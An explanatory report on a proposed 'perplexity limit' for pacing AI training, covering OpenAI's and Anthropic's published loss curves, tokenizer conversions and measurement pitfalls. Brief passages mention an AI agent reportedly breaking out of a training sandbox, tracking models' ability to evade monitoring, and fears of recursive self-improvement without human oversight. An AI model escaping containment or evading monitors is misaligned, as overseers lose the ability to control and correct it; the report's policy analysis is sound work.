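# Measuring and verifying perplexity limits across rival AI labs

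## What is a perplexity limit, and who has proposed one?

A perplexity limit is an agreement among AI developers not to train a language model past a chosen level of skill at predicting text until they have met a stated safety condition. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower score means better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed the limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released on 22 November 2026, he argued for perplexity as a common yardstick and published OpenAI's own scores.

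Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models, responded within two weeks with its own scores and several reservations. As of early December 2026, no lab had publicly accepted a numerical limit. Each of the two companies measures its models on its own private code, so the published scores don't show whose models predict better or whether the same limit would be equally strict for both.

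### How a language model learns, and how developers test it

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be short words, pieces of longer words, numbers or punctuation marks. A fixed rule called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and different model families use different tokenizers. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

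Models learn to do this in pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of that token. A model that has been pretrained this way but not trained further is called a base model.

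Post-training is everything that follows. It includes reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well on a test or that a judge rates highly. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, instead describes post-training as letting the model access knowledge it gained in pretraining. The products people use have been through both stages, but the perplexity scores in Pachocki's proposal come only from the base model.

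A fair test of prediction needs held-out text, meaning text the developer has kept out of training. A model that met a passage many times during pretraining may have memorised it, so a near-perfect score on that passage would be weak evidence of how it handles new text. OpenAI uses its own unpublished source code, which is convenient because nobody can scrape it from the web by accident, although the company still has to keep it out of its training runs. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, note that the test set stayed fixed across the 13 models in the published series.

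### Loss and perplexity

The score starts from the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a test text of N tokens, with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the loss is

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where ln is the natural logarithm. The unit is the nat per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

The minus sign makes the result positive, since the logarithm of any probability below 1 is negative. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

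Suppose a model has read "Water boils", the text continues "at 100 degrees Celsius", and the tokenizer treats each of those last four items as one token. The probabilities below are invented.

| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| at | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| degrees | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| Celsius | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| Total | | 3.219 |

Dividing the total by four gives a loss of about 0.80, and raising e to that power gives a perplexity of about 2.24. On average, the model did as well as if it had been choosing among 2.24 equally likely options at each step. A shortcut is to calculate perplexity directly from the probabilities. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.04, the probability the model assigned to the whole continuation. The inverse of 0.04 is 25, and the fourth root of 25 is about 2.24.

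Because the calculation multiplies probabilities, a single very low one raises the perplexity sharply. If the model had given "100" a probability of 0.01 and the other three probabilities had stayed the same, the perplexity would have risen from 2.24 to 5. A model therefore gets a low perplexity by being right and by avoiding confident mistakes.

"Log-perplexity", "cross-entropy loss" and, in this debate, "pretraining loss" all mean the loss as defined above. OpenAI plots the loss rather than the perplexity. Its figures run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 0.76 for a recent model, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). That is a fall in perplexity from roughly 2.7 options to 2.1. The change looks small because most tokens in ordinary code are easy to guess, which keeps the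 average low for weak and strong models alike.

### Prediction and compression

Pachocki's case rests on an equivalence between predicting text and compressing it. He describes the core of modern AI as training a compressor, "or, equivalently, predictor", on a very large body of data, and links the claim to the source coding theorem of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. If a sender and a receiver hold identical copies of a model, both copies compute the same probabilities at every step, so the sender has to transmit only enough information to identify the token that came next. Arithmetic coding does this with a number between 0 and 1. Each token narrows the range in which the number can lie, in proportion to the token's probability, and after "at 100 degrees Celsius" the range is 0.04 wide. Specifying a number in that range takes about 4.6 bits, apart from a small overhead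 for the message as a whole. This is the total loss of 3.219 nats converted to bits, so a model with a lower loss compresses the text further, by the same amount. Without a model, picking four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would take about 66 bits. Conversely, a compressor that gives some continuations shorter codes than others has in effect ranked them by probability.

Shannon's theorem also sets a floor on average code length equal to the entropy of the source, which is the unpredictability that would remain even for an ideal predictor. Loss on real text cannot fall to zero, and nobody knows exactly how low it can go.

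Unlike the points above, the claim that good compression leads to intelligence is not a mathematical result. The argument for it is that a model can compress text further only by finding regularities in it. To give "Celsius" a high probability, the model needs something like the fact about boiling water, and to predict the last line of a function, it has to keep track of what the function computes. Pachocki writes that the other methods in AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that this process produces. The support for that view is largely correlational. OpenAI's newer base models predict better, and the products built on them can do more. Raschka finds it fascinating how well the score still tracks perceived real-world performance, but points out that it measures prediction, not success at tasks.

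### What Pachocki asked for

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to slow the pace of AI together. Cornelißen (2026) observes in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that the obvious question of how to measure that pace then had no answer. Pachocki's essay proposes perplexity as a metric "to compare between model developers and inform shared safety standards".

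In Kaplan's summary, labs would each adopt "common limits", using loss together with other measurements, and would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The proposal allows for a series of limits, each with its own condition. It ties the pace of capability to the pace of safety research instead of to the calendar, so a lab that learned to monitor its models sooner could move on sooner.

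*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (Reuters, 2026) and *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) both presented the idea as limits for the industry. This is slightly firmer than Kaplan's wording, that labs could "individually" use the measure. Parallel promises to respect the same number are a weaker arrangement than a joint regime with someone to enforce it, and they rely more on each lab's willingness to measure itself honestly.

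Better models have lower losses, so a ceiling on capability is a minimum for the loss. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the labs set a first limit of 0.70 and a second of 0.60 on one agreed scale. A lab whose base model had reached 0.72 partway through pretraining could continue to 0.70, then would have to stop until its monitoring passed the first milestone. After that, it could continue to 0.60. The lab could track its loss during training by scoring checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save along the way. Perplexity doesn't measure whether monitoring has reached its milestone, so that needs a separate test.

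Developers already report benchmark scores, which usually measure the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model solves. Once the best models solve nearly all of the tasks, the scores no longer show which is stronger. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, Pachocki argues that perplexity has remained a reliable gauge of raw capability while benchmarks have gone stale within months of release. The Rupture Brief says that OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019.

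Another alternative is to limit computing power. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes a METR staff member who writes as Tenobrus. Speaking personally, Tenobrus was not sure that perplexity was exactly the right metric for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone. Part of the recent acceleration seems to come from developers getting more out of each unit of computing. A loss cap would account for that gain, at least where it occurs in pretraining, while a compute cap would not.

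Pachocki also claims, according to Faisal, that transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge below a loss of about 0.8. A limit depends most on this link between loss and ability, which is less secure than the scores themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, remarked in a comment reproduced by thezvi that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI matched losses with abilities after it had built the models, but whoever sets a limit has to do this before the model exists.

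According to thezvi, OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set behind its published scores is small, so a few unusual files can sway the average more easily. Pachocki concedes that publishing the scores is also a commercial disadvantage because it gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. thezvi adds two objections that apply directly to a common limit. The score leaves out everything after pretraining, and it shifts with the tokenizer, the training data and other features that vary between model families, which makes scores from different labs hard to compare.

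### The replies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while and hoped that the field could agree on common limits. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for tracking progress and for setting limits in many possible pacing schemes. Thezvi urged Anthropic, Google and others to publish their own scores, and thought it acceptable if outsiders could not compare them at first, because the most useful thing to know was how scores changed within one model family. Scores that cannot be compared across labs are reasonable for tracking progress, but a common limit requires the same number to mean the same thing in every lab.

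On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took the idea further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They set out two principles for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The first, as quoted by Downes (2026) in *People must remain in control of the future*, is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman backed perplexity as the measure of progress and called it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people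 can still monitor what models do.

They also argued for acting together, because without shared rules a cautious lab falls behind its rivals. Constantin reports that in September an AI agent broke out of a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI then halted both the training and the testing of its strongest models "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, dismissed the text as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This overstates the case, since the principles do require proof of safeguards at each step, but it is hard to fault as a description of what currently binds OpenAI, because a limit without a figure does not stop any training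 run.

The first principle concerns AI "relative to people", but a loss is an average over the tokens of a test text, and no value of it marks the level of human ability. Somebody would have to work out which loss corresponds to which degree of superiority over people, and then revise the answer as post-training improved.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. He said he wanted to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors and people lose control. But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, the first being that it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports that he wants developers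 to track three things besides loss: the overall capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. He also raised the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the labs, which The Rupture Brief did not find in either of the OpenAI essays.

Pachocki has continued to argue for a limit. "We must establish a stopping point," he told MIT Technology Review in an interview that The Rupture Brief dates to 7 December. The two companies agree that loss is worth publishing and that a shared measure would help, but they have not agreed on a limit. Neither has publicly committed not to train below a particular loss.

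### What a limit across labs would have to settle

If two labs announced the same limit, whether they had made the same promise would depend first on their units. For example, a second model's tokenizer might split "Celsius" in the earlier sentence about boiling water into "Cel" and "sius". If that model gives "Cel" a probability of 0.4 and is then certain of "sius", it has predicted the passage exactly as well as the first model. The total loss is still 3.219, but it is spread over five tokens instead of four, so the reported loss per token falls from 0.80 to 0.64. A lab could therefore appear to have crossed a limit, or to have stayed clear of it, because of how its tokenizer splits text.

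The labs would also need to measure loss on the same text, or have a reliable way to convert between losses measured on different texts. Repetitive code is easier to predict than dense, unusual code, so one model can have very different losses on two codebases. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own codebase.

Equal perplexity scores might not mean equal capability, even when they are measured in the same units on the same text. Vladimir Ivanov tested this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models whose weights anyone can download and adjusting the scores so that they did not depend on the tokenizer. Ivanov estimates that when base-model perplexity was held constant, finished models still gained capability about half as fast as the leading open models did overall. A product with a score of 0.70 would then be more capable than one with the same score a year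 earlier, and two labs with different post-training could be equally far from the limit with quite different systems.

The score also has to reflect the model's actual capability. Ivanov gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. He suspects that less silly tricks of the same kind may exist. A lab under a limit would have a motive to look for them, since a worse score would let it keep training.

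A limit constrains a lab only if it covers every model the lab trains. Outsiders normally learn of a model when its developer chooses to announce it, as OpenAI did when it published a chart that included an internal model it had not released. Accurate scores for every announced model therefore wouldn't show whether the lab had also trained an unannounced base model with a perplexity below the limit.

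## What did OpenAI and Anthropic measure, and what can their two curves show?

OpenAI and Anthropic ran different tests, so any difference between their published losses, or in how fast those losses fall, partly reflects the tests. OpenAI's losses fall from about 0.99 to 0.73, and Anthropic's from about 0.31 to 0.23. The first Claude model, from March 2023, has less than half the published loss of the strongest model OpenAI had built by November 2026, but nobody believes that it predicts text better.

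### OpenAI's test

OpenAI scores its base models on one fixed collection of its own held-out code and plots the losses against time. OpenAI calls this collection its "current main evaluation dataset", according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a short list of the claims in OpenAI's essay. The word "current" suggests that OpenAI used earlier test sets and later scored its old models on newer text.

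Testing every model on the same fixed set of files may not be equally fair to all of them. If the code dates from 2025 or 2026, it would use libraries and programming habits that appeared after GPT-3.5's training data ended, and part of that model's 0.99 would reflect its age. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the date of the code, and also on the amount of code, which OpenAI concedes is small.

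The table combines the rounded figures that overfeed.news attributes to OpenAI with more precise figures from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on both companies' charts by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心.

| OpenAI model | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
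| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

The last row is a forecast. The figure of 0.76 is better supported, because OpenAI says a model at about that loss began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-6.2 Astra fits the description. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that the model was either Astra or an internal model built on the same pretraining.

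GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, although o1 was much better at solving problems. OpenAI had trained o1 to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. A perplexity test doesn't let a model do this. OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, so the chart doesn't show whatever o1 gained from it.

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out the unreleased model. The first falls by about 0.022 a year. The second starts in February 2026 and falls by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. METR has since widened the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

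The range is wide partly because the scores before 2026 don't look much like a steady decline. They fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, equal to about three and a half years of decline at 0.022 a year, and then hardly moved. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar scores, as do GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. Comparing 2026 with the plateau alone therefore gives a larger acceleration than including the early drop.

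### Anthropic's test

Anthropic also scores base models on its own code. Kaplan's chart goes back to Claude 1, and 机器之心 reports these values from it:

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss (Anthropic's units) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
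| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The chart labels three of these points "Internal models". In his caption, Kaplan identifies the one with the lowest loss as the strongest model Anthropic now uses internally.

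The unreleased models also make the dates hard to compare. Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August, before it released Fable 5.2 with a loss of 0.237. A curve plotted by release date therefore lags one plotted by when each model existed. OpenAI's chart, as Raschka describes it, uses "release or evaluation date", so it also mixes the two kinds of date. If a lab releases its models sooner after training them, or adds unreleased models at the right-hand end, its curve gets steeper without any model getting better.

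The result can also depend on when in training a lab scores the model. Towards the end of pretraining, developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, and the loss typically falls as they do so. A checkpoint from just before that phase will score worse than the finished base model. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says that how a lab handles the learning rate at the end of training is one of the choices that can alter a reported loss. If a lab scored finished base models in some years and earlier checkpoints in others, the switch would create jumps in its curve.

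### Why the heights cannot be compared

Kaplan's warning about the two charts has reached readers in two versions. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports him as saying that each lab measures loss on its own code, so that only the slopes can be compared. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each lab also uses its own units, and only the shapes can be compared. Slope and shape sound like the same thing, but a simple model of the loss separates them:

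loss = E + u × R

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have on the lab's test text, because some details are unpredictable, such as an arbitrary number in a configuration file or a programmer's choice of variable name. R is a model's avoidable error, which falls as models improve and would be zero for an ideal predictor. The formula assumes that R is on the same scale for both labs. The factor u converts R into the loss the lab reports. It depends partly on the unit, since a loss per token is larger than the same loss per byte, and partly on the text, since the same gain in skill lowers the loss more on some code than on other code.

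Suppose two labs both use a u of 0.5 and report a loss of 0.70. If E is 0.60 for the first lab's code, its model has an R of 0.2. If the second lab's code is more predictable, with an E of 0.40, its model has an R of 0.6 and three times as much avoidable error.

A different u can just as easily make two labs report different numbers for equal models. If both labs have a model with an R of 0.5, the first lab reports 0.80 with an E of 0.50 and a u of 0.6, while the second reports 0.20 with an E of 0.10 and a u of 0.2.

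The published scores give only an upper bound on E, because no model can be expected to beat an ideal predictor. E could be anywhere from zero to about 0.73 on OpenAI's code, and from zero to about 0.225, in Anthropic's units, on Anthropic's code.

Different units alone could account for the size of the gap. For illustration, if OpenAI's tokenizer averaged four bytes of code per token, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 nats per token would equal 0.19 nats per byte, or 0.27 bits per byte. Fable 5.2's 0.237 lies between those two figures, so Astra would appear to be ahead if Anthropic's unit were nats per byte, and Fable would if it were bits per byte. Even if the unit were known, the ranking would mean little, because the models are predicting different code.

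Kaplan is right that the heights of the two curves can't be compared. This is a serious problem for a common limit, because a cap of 0.70 on OpenAI's scale has no meaning on Anthropic's, and applying the same number there would have stopped Anthropic before Claude 1.

### Slopes and ratios

Subtracting one of a lab's scores from another removes E:

L₁ − L₂ = u × (R₁ − R₂)

Here L₁ and L₂ are the losses of an earlier and a later model from the same lab, and R₁ and R₂ are their avoidable errors. Unpredictable material in a lab's code raises its curve but doesn't flatten it. However, the factor u still multiplies every slope.

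This makes a large difference for the published figures. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.025 in the seven months between Mythos Preview in April and the unreleased model of November, or about 0.043 a year. OpenAI's fitted rate for 2026 is 0.156, which looks 3.6 times as fast. Assuming four bytes per token, OpenAI's rate becomes 0.039 nats per byte a year. If Anthropic reports in nats per byte, the two labs were improving at nearly the same pace. oaoage's version of the warning is therefore too weak, because slopes are safe to compare only if u is equal, and a shared unit would not ensure that as long as the texts differ.

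Dividing one drop by another drop from the same lab removes u too:

(L₁ − L₂) / (L₂ − L₃) = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₂ − R₃)

Faisal's version, about shapes, holds up in the sense that one can compare how much each lab sped up relative to its own past. METR puts OpenAI's speedup at a factor of four to ten. For Anthropic, a rough calculation from end points gives a fall of about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, and the 0.043 a year since then is roughly double that. But METR left OpenAI's unreleased model out of its fit. Leaving out Anthropic's unreleased model as well cuts the fall since Mythos Preview from 0.025 to 0.013, which removes much of the apparent acceleration.

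These figures are crude. The dates are accurate to the month at best, and 机器之心's list has no model between February 2025 and April 2026, so a bend early in 2026 would be hard to see. METR judges that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR adds that part of the contrast may come from the earlier years, when OpenAI's curve was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. A lab can therefore have a high ratio because its earlier progress had stalled, while a lab that improved steadily throughout would have a ratio of 1 and could be well ahead.

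The same arithmetic helps in comparing the unreleased models. OpenAI's is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's latest is 0.012 below Fable 5.2. OpenAI's gap is more than twice as large, but as a share of each lab's total fall since its first plotted model, the gaps are similar, at 13 per cent for OpenAI and 16 per cent for Anthropic. On that measure they look about equally important, provided GPT-3.5 and Astra are about as far apart in R as Claude 1 and Fable 5.2, which can't be checked from the curves.

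All of this assumes that the loss is a straight-line function of R, which is doubtful because a codebase mixes easy tokens with hard ones. On a text made up mostly of routine code, the loss will fall early and then have little room to improve, while on a more demanding text it can keep falling. As an invented example, suppose three successive models have R of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and their loss is 0.3 + 0.5 × R on text A and 0.1 + 0.5 × R² on text B.

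| Model | R | Loss on text A | Loss on text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.505 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.280 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.450 | 0.145 |

On text A the loss drops by 0.15 twice, so progress looks steady. On text B it drops by 0.225 and then by 0.135, so the same lab with the same models seems to be slowing down. If OpenAI's code behaved like one of these texts and Anthropic's like the other, comparing ratios would be as misleading as comparing heights.

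Using a single R also assumes that the labs' models have similar relative strengths. One lab's models might be relatively strong on Python and another's on the low-level code that runs chips, in which case no single number would describe both.

Even if the relation between R and loss is curved, each lab can still rank its own models, as long as a lower R always means a lower loss. A smooth curve in the relation also cannot turn steady progress into a sharp corner, only into a gradual bend. So if OpenAI's line really has a corner in early 2026, either its models started improving faster or something about the measurement changed. There is considerable doubt about whether the corner is real, because a fit made of two straight segments will put a corner into any series that bends.

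### Is the bend in OpenAI's curve real?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on the risks of advanced technology, has raised two doubts about OpenAI's chart. According to thezvi, the first is that the curve's shape may be an artifact of measurement.

That could happen in several ways. In a small test set, a few files that happen to suit the newest models could pull their average down. If the code is recent, older models are at a disadvantage unrelated to their general skill, and OpenAI's own models may even have written some of the code. thezvi also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would alter u partway through the series. That change came two years too early to have caused a corner in February 2026, but it could have made the preceding stretch look flatter than it was and so inflated the ratio.

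thezvi doubts that the shape is an artifact, while granting that it might be. The plateau agrees with his understanding of the company's history, in which OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, is the exception, and it shows up on the chart as one.

gw gives a fuller account of why the corner should be there. By this account it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Then, around March 2026, came a model known as Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining followed some five or six months later, long enough for another of the largest training runs, which outsiders usually put at three to four months. On this reading OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the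 ordinary research of two years in one go, and then used computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. gw does not claim that this is definitely true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

This explanation is plausible, and it draws on public information about OpenAI as well as the losses. But gw devised it after seeing the bend, and even if pretraining really improved, a measurement effect could have exaggerated the improvement. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year from 0.732, it would enter the range of 0.68 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and reach 0.68 in four. There is less reason to expect that rate to last if 2026 was a year of catching up. OpenAI, however, says that a similar avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

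Other measures of capability give Ord's first doubt some support. METR finds no matching break in two indexes that combine many benchmarks, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own. This would be expected if the break in the loss data were an artifact. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, propose a different explanation in a research note that Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use a long output, and progress in that skill can raise benchmark results while the base model's loss barely changes. If OpenAI's models gained from lower loss and from better use of long outputs in different proportions at different times, the benchmark trend could stay smooth while the loss first stalled and then fell sharply. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports, but it fits GPT-4o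 and o1 well. Anthropic's curve is weak evidence that the break is real, since the company's loss, measured on different code, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026.

Ord's second doubt applies even if every number on the chart is exact. OpenAI tests on code, and developers now emphasize code more in training. A lab could lower its loss on this test by doubling the share of code in its training data, without its models getting better at predicting anything else. Raschka considers the curve good evidence that pretraining is still improving, but he also names the amount of code in the training mix as one likely source of gains.

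Ivanov replies that the choice of text made little difference in his own study, where code, web text and mixed data gave similar results. But he was studying how capability grows at a fixed perplexity in open-weight models, not why OpenAI's loss fell so fast in 2026. OpenAI could address that question more directly by scoring the same base models on recent prose. If the bend also appeared there, extra code in the training data would be a poor explanation for it.

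## Can scores from models with different tokenizers be put on one scale?

Scores from models with different tokenizers can be put on one scale if every model is scored on exactly the same text. Labs can divide each model's total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. They must first agree on how to compute the total loss, because it changes with the amount of earlier text the model is given and with several other settings.

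### How a tokenizer cuts text

Most developers build their tokenizers by byte-pair encoding (BPE). Computers store text as bytes, each of which has one of 256 values. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, "é" usually takes two, and most Chinese characters take three. In byte-level BPE, a program starts with a large sample of text and a vocabulary of the 256 byte values. It finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often, merges them into a new symbol, adds that symbol to the vocabulary, and repeats. In a sample of code, "r" and "e" might merge early, then "re" and "t", and later "return" becomes a single token. The developer stops the process at a chosen vocabulary size. The tokenizer then applies the same merges in the same order to new text.

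More rounds produce longer tokens, so a larger vocabulary usually splits a text into fewer tokens. Each token contains more text, so it is harder to predict. As with the two ways of splitting "Celsius", models that predict a text equally well have the same total loss, but those that split it into fewer tokens have a higher loss per token.

Vocabulary size isn't the only influence. A tokenizer built from English prose will have few long tokens for code, however large its vocabulary.

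### From loss per token to bits per byte

To remove the token count, multiply the loss per token by the number of tokens, which gives back the total loss in nats. Then divide by the number of bytes. One bit equals ln 2 nats, or about 0.693, so a further division by ln 2 converts the result to bits:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Suppose two models read the same million bytes of code and each has a total loss of 225,000 nats.

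| | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 5 |
| Loss (nats per token) | 0.90 | 1.125 |
| Perplexity | 2.46 | 3.08 |
| Bits per byte | 0.325 | 0.325 |

Each model could compress the file to about 41,000 bytes. But with a limit of 1.00 nats per token, the lab with tokenizer A would already have broken the limit, while the lab with tokenizer B could keep training.

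On the day Pachocki's essay appeared, Davidmanheim (2026) raised this problem in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. He wrote that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would place Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. By his account, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI quickly replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard.

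Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*, a July 2026 blog post from a company that sells AI coding tools, gives a rough idea of the size of the difference. It reports token counts for one 2,888-character file of TypeScript code. The last column below shows what the loss per token would be with each tokenizer if every model predicted the file as well as a GPT model with a loss of 0.76 per token.

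| Tokenizer | Tokens | Characters per token | Loss per token for equal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.x | 681 | 4.24 | 0.76 |
| Grok 4.5 | 718 | 4.02 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 788 | 3.66 | 0.66 |
| Claude, older | 898 | 3.22 | 0.58 |
| Claude, newest | 1,178 | 2.45 | 0.44 |

According to Playcode, Anthropic's tokenizer produces 1.73 times as many tokens as OpenAI's for the TypeScript file, so a limit of 0.70 for OpenAI would correspond to about 0.40 for Anthropic. For English prose the ratio is only about 1.4, which would make the equivalent limit 0.50. Because the ratio varies with the text, a lab has to count the tokens in the actual test text.

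Fable 5.2's score of 0.237 is far below the 0.44 in the last row, so the number of tokens alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two labs' scores. If Anthropic's published curve showed raw loss per token, the switch to its newest tokenizer should have lowered the curve by about 24 per cent in one step, but the largest step between successive models is about 10 per cent. Anthropic's own code may tokenize differently from one TypeScript file, but the company probably either corrected for the switch or used a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

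Researchers have made this kind of conversion for years. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared models by bits per character, which is nearly the same as bits per byte for ordinary code. More recently, Ivanov put 19 open-weight models, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion weights, on a tokenizer-independent scale. He left out DeepSeek V4 Pro only because it didn't fit on his machine. The OpenAI staff were right that the adjustment is not hard for anyone who can run the models.

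### Did OpenAI correct for its own change of tokenizer?

OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer, which has about 100,000 tokens, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4o uses o200k, which has about 200,000. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI's chart corrects for this change, a concern thezvi passed on. Raschka describes the plotted figure as an average over the target tokens, but that would be true whether the chart is uncorrected or OpenAI divided every model's total loss by the same token count.

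If there was no correction, the chart understates the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, because o200k's longer tokens are harder to predict. The size of the understatement depends on how many fewer tokens o200k needs for OpenAI's test code. The table restates GPT-4's score of 0.91 in o200k tokens for several possible reductions and compares each result with GPT-4o's 0.904.

| Fewer tokens with o200k | GPT-4's loss, restated | Improvement to GPT-4o |
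|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0.006 |
| 2 per cent | 0.929 | 0.025 |
| 5 per cent | 0.958 | 0.054 |
| 10 per cent | 1.011 | 0.107 |

A reduction of 5 per cent would mean that the chart understates the improvement by nearly 0.05. Spread over the three years or so before the break in the curve, this would raise the early rate of decline from 0.022 a year to about 0.038. Cotra and Denain's estimated speedup would then shrink from seven times to about four. The 2026 models would still be improving much faster than their predecessors.

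The true reduction on code is probably towards the low end of the table, because the larger vocabulary mainly helps with languages other than English. OpenAI has published both vocabularies, so anyone can count tokens on public code, but only OpenAI can count them on its private test set. It could settle the question by publishing both counts or replotting the series in bits per byte.

### The other ways to cut the same text

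Bits per byte corrects for the token count but not for every effect of the tokenizer. A model with "Celsius" in its vocabulary normally also has "Cel", "sius" and each individual letter. The word has six gaps between letters, and each gap can be a cut or not, so there are up to 64 ways to split it into tokens. A 20-character string can have more than 500,000.

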